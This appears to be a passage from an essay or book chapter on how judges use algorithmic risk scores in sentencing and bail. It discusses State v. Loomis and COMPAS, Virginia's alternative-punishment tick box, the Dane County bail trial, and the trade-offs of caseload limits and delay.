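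Age shows how the purposes can conflict. Suppose a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same burglary. The younger one will probably get a higher score, because young people reoffend more often. A judge may accept that prediction and still give the younger burglar a lighter sentence, because immaturity makes them less blameworthy.

Sentencing has no simple equivalent of a wrong AI output. A lender can check an income figure against a payslip, but two careful judges can disagree about a sentence without either having missed anything. A court could plant a false arrest record in a practice file, though not in a real case, to see whether judges notice it. This wouldn't show whether they weigh blame well. The override rate is even harder to interpret than usual, because a judge who departs from the score may still accept its prediction.

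### What a court may do with a secret score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. They dropped the related charges, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

The report prepared for the judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Three bars rated Loomis's risk from one to ten, and all were high. When the judge ruled out probation, he mentioned the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under earlier supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

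Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, partly because the company treated its method as a trade secret. He couldn't find out how COMPAS weighed his answers, so he couldn't show that the result was wrong. An expert witness testified that the judge didn't know which population COMPAS had compared Loomis with.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge but restricted how judges may use the tool:

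- A judge may consider the score when diverting a low-risk offender from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, or setting the conditions of that supervision.
- The score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor on whether supervision is safe.
- The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.
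- The report must warn the judge about the tool's weaknesses, including the secrecy, the possibility of racial bias and the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin.

The court also wanted judges to know that the score describes groups. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

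On secrecy, the court reasoned that Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as the number of his earlier arrests, and could argue that the score was wrong. This protects a defendant much better against a false record than against a badly designed formula, because a lawyer can show that an arrest belonged to somebody else but not that the tool gives arrests too much weight.

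Requiring a judge to give independent reasons is a stronger safeguard than setting a minimum review time, because an appeal court can examine the reasons. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote that judges must set out on the record a meaningful process of reasoning about the tool.

But a judge's stated reasons don't show how much the score mattered. The trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and the higher court gave weight to that statement. A judge can sincerely believe this and be mistaken. Evidence from Virginia suggests that scores change sentences, at least on average.

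### Virginia's tick box

In July 2002 Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences when the state's voluntary guidelines recommended jail or prison. The state aimed to divert the lowest-risk quarter to probation or, in some cases, a shorter jail term.

A probation officer or prosecutor works out the score on paper. The judge receives a cover sheet with the recommended range of sentences and, below it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". A tick means the score is low. To see the score, the judge has to leaf through the worksheets.

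Stevenson and Doleac first compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off. The two groups were very similar, except that only one received the recommendation. Offenders in that group were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore affected sentencing, but judges followed it in only 44% of the cases that had one.

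The researchers then compared sentences before and after the score was introduced, using offenders it didn't cover to account for other changes. The overall incarceration rate stayed the same. Judges had become more lenient with people who had a tick and, it seems, harsher with people who didn't, although the state had meant the tool only to reduce punishment. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the score less over time.

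Virginia has since revised the tool, but judges still often depart from its recommendations. In the year to June 2025, they gave an alternative punishment to about 49% of the offenders for whom the tool recommended one.

The judges' reasons matter more than the rate. Being under 30 added 13 points to the original score, while having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult added nine. Judges were still lenient with young people. The gap in incarceration between defendants under 23 and older ones widened by four percentage points, compared with 15 in simulations where judges always followed the tool. The journal version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), concludes that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

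The score was also a weak predictor of reoffending. According to the *Online Appendix*, an offender who went on to commit another felony had a higher score than one who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A more complex model with much more data reached 59%. A judge who spent longer studying the score would not have learned much more about the offender's future.

Departures can be unfair too. Among people with similar scores and recommended sentences, black defendants received sentences about an eighth longer than others, even after researchers adjusted for the judge and several personal characteristics. As with a biased credit model, nobody could detect this disparity from a single case.

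Virginia requires judges to give written reasons when they depart from the sentencing guidelines. But for a low-risk offender, both the ordinary range and the alternative punishment count as within the guidelines, so a judge can ignore a recommendation for the alternative without giving a reason. This spares judges the extra work that discouraged corrections in the emissions experiment, but there may be no record of why they did not follow more than half of the recommendations.

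A separate score for sex offenders could only raise the upper end of the recommended range, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% on average. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than imprisoning someone who wouldn't have. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave lenient judges political cover, because they could put some of the blame on the score if the person reoffended.

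### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives cleaner evidence than the Virginia study, which compares groups after the fact, though it concerns bail rather than sentencing. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from 1,891 first hearings after an arrest. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature. The researchers calculated the recommendation for every case, and the judge saw it in about half.

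| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision differed from the tool's | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge agreed with the tool's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when it was on file and in 69.9% when the judge couldn't see it, so showing it raised agreement by less than six percentage points. The 75.5% figure alone could therefore overstate how much the judge relied on the tool. In about 70% of the cases where the judge saw the recommendation and disagreed with it, the judge released someone for whom the tool had recommended cash bail.

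Showing the judge the tool's recommendation didn't make decisions significantly more accurate, measured by whether people missed court or committed new crimes. Decisions based on the tool alone would have been worse than the judge's in some respects, particularly in requiring cash bail more often from people who would have done neither.

The experiment involved only one judge, who may not be typical. Raji and Liu also argue that a judge who sees a score in only half of the cases may disregard it to treat everyone alike. If so, the same judge might respond more strongly to a score that appeared in every file. The experiment varied whether the judge saw the recommendation but not how long the hearing lasted, so it can't show whether more time would have changed anything.

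Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from these and other studies that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, with little sign of over-reliance. This differs markedly from the heart-sound trial, where doctors followed a failing AI. Judges may be more resistant because they have their own view of the case and their own aims, and must defend the decision under their own name. But most of this evidence comes from the United States, and from tools that supply a number or a tick. A language model that drafts a ruling also supplies the reasons, which may weaken a judge's main protection against deferring to it.

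### Why a timer on the score measures little

A judge can take in a ticked box or three bars in seconds. If software kept the page open for two minutes, the log would record two minutes of review, but the judge would have nothing more to read. Under the Loomis ruling, the score can't determine the sentence, so a judge who spends a long time on it isn't necessarily being careful. The judge could better use that time to consider the rest of the report, a letter from the offender's employer or what the victim told the court.

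In many cases the timer would also start too late. At the time of the study, nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas. The lawyers could see the risk score while they negotiated, and their agreement often specified the sentence. By the time the judge saw the agreement and could accept or reject it, the score might already have affected the outcome, for example if the prosecutor had refused to offer probation without a tick. Stevenson and Doleac report that officials were also less likely to fill in the risk worksheet when the lawyers had agreed on a sentence.

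A timer makes more sense for an AI-written draft, because nobody can check a 3,000-word ruling in 20 seconds. But a judge could still wait out the timer without reading the draft. It would be safer to have the judge write down a proposed sentence and the main reasons for it before opening the draft. Experiments in which people answer before seeing the AI's output have had mixed results, but in a court the note would also show whether the judge's reasons changed after reading the draft.

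### Preparation, the defence and the docket

Research on risk scores includes little about how long a judge needs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi organise the field around three questions, none of them about time: how well the tools predict, whether they predict better than people, and how they affect judges' decisions. The Israeli parole boards' pace of about six minutes per case can't serve as a standard for sentencing.

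Figures from California's workload study imply that the average felony takes roughly seven times as much of a judge's time as the average case, though that includes all work on the case, not just the sentencing hearing. The Los Angeles Times describes the Los Angeles court as understaffed and facing a "workload crisis".

When the day's list of cases (the docket) grows, a judge is likely to cut preparation first. Suppose a judge has 431 minutes for casework, the figure California uses, and each sentencing needs a 40-minute hearing and 50 minutes of preparation, both invented for this example.

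| Sentencings in a day | Minutes in court | Minutes left to prepare each case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 | 68 |
| 6 | 240 | 32 |
| 8 | 320 | 14 |
| 10 | 400 | 3 |

The judge has time to spare with four cases, but with ten has only three minutes to read each file and will probably rely more on the lawyers' summaries, the score or an AI's draft. An observer in court would notice nothing wrong, because every defendant still gets a full 40 minutes. A caseload limit for judges should therefore count preparation as well as hearings.

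The defence also needs time before the hearing. Suppose a report lists 12 arrests, and four of them belong to another man with the same name. The judge can't tell this from the file. The defendant will probably notice, but a lawyer has to obtain the records that prove it, which may take days. Giving the defence the score and its inputs at least ten working days before sentencing, as a rule, would do more to catch this error than any timer on the judge's screen. Reducing the number of clients per lawyer, as Washington's new limits for public defenders are meant to do, would also help.

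Access to the formula makes the check quicker and more useful. With a points system like Virginia's, a lawyer who finds a false entry can subtract the points and see whether the client now falls below the cut-off. With COMPAS, the lawyer can correct the answer but can't calculate the new score. Someone has to rerun the assessment, and the court should postpone sentencing until then. If the defence can't see the score in time, the judge can sentence without it.

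### The objection about delay

Fewer cases per judge can mean longer waits, and for those waiting in jail, the delay can do more harm than a hurried hearing. The backlog in the Crown Courts of England and Wales reached a record of more than 80,000 cases in 2026, according to *UK government trials AI tools in courts to cut backlog* (Bicer, 2026).

Suppose 100 people a month need sentencing at a court where four judges have been taking 25 each. A new limit of 20 per judge cuts the monthly total to 80. After six months, 120 people are waiting, and a defendant who joins the line then will wait about six weeks. If that defendant is in jail and would have received probation, the limit keeps them there six weeks longer for the sake of a better hearing.

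A fifth judge would restore the total to 100 and stop the queue from growing, though clearing the existing queue would take extra sittings. Judges are expensive, and a government can't appoint them quickly. But without the limit, defendants would still bear the shortage, because judges would prepare less for each case. The court can also hear people in custody first, especially those who are likely to go free.

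A court could also use the tool less. If checking and arguing about the score takes ten of the 90 minutes that a sentencing needs, leaving it out cuts each case to 80 minutes. The four judges could then decide 90 cases instead of 80 in their 7,200 minutes, which halves the shortfall. Virginia's results suggest that public safety might decline only a little, but some low-risk offenders could lose a chance to avoid prison. A court might therefore keep the score only for cases where it could lead to a lighter sentence.

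AI can also save time on work other than recommending sentences. Judges in England and Wales plan to use a tool that identifies cases ready for trial and groups similar hearings together, and the Ministry of Justice expects its transcription tool to save probation staff the equivalent of 18,750 calendar days a year. Whether defendants benefit depends on how the courts use the time. If a court fills every saved hour with more cases, its judges will have no more time to prepare for each one than before.

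Hurried sentencing can cause delay, because a defendant who doubts the judge's reasons may challenge them. Loomis lost his challenge, but it still took two more hearings and a ruling from the state's highest court.
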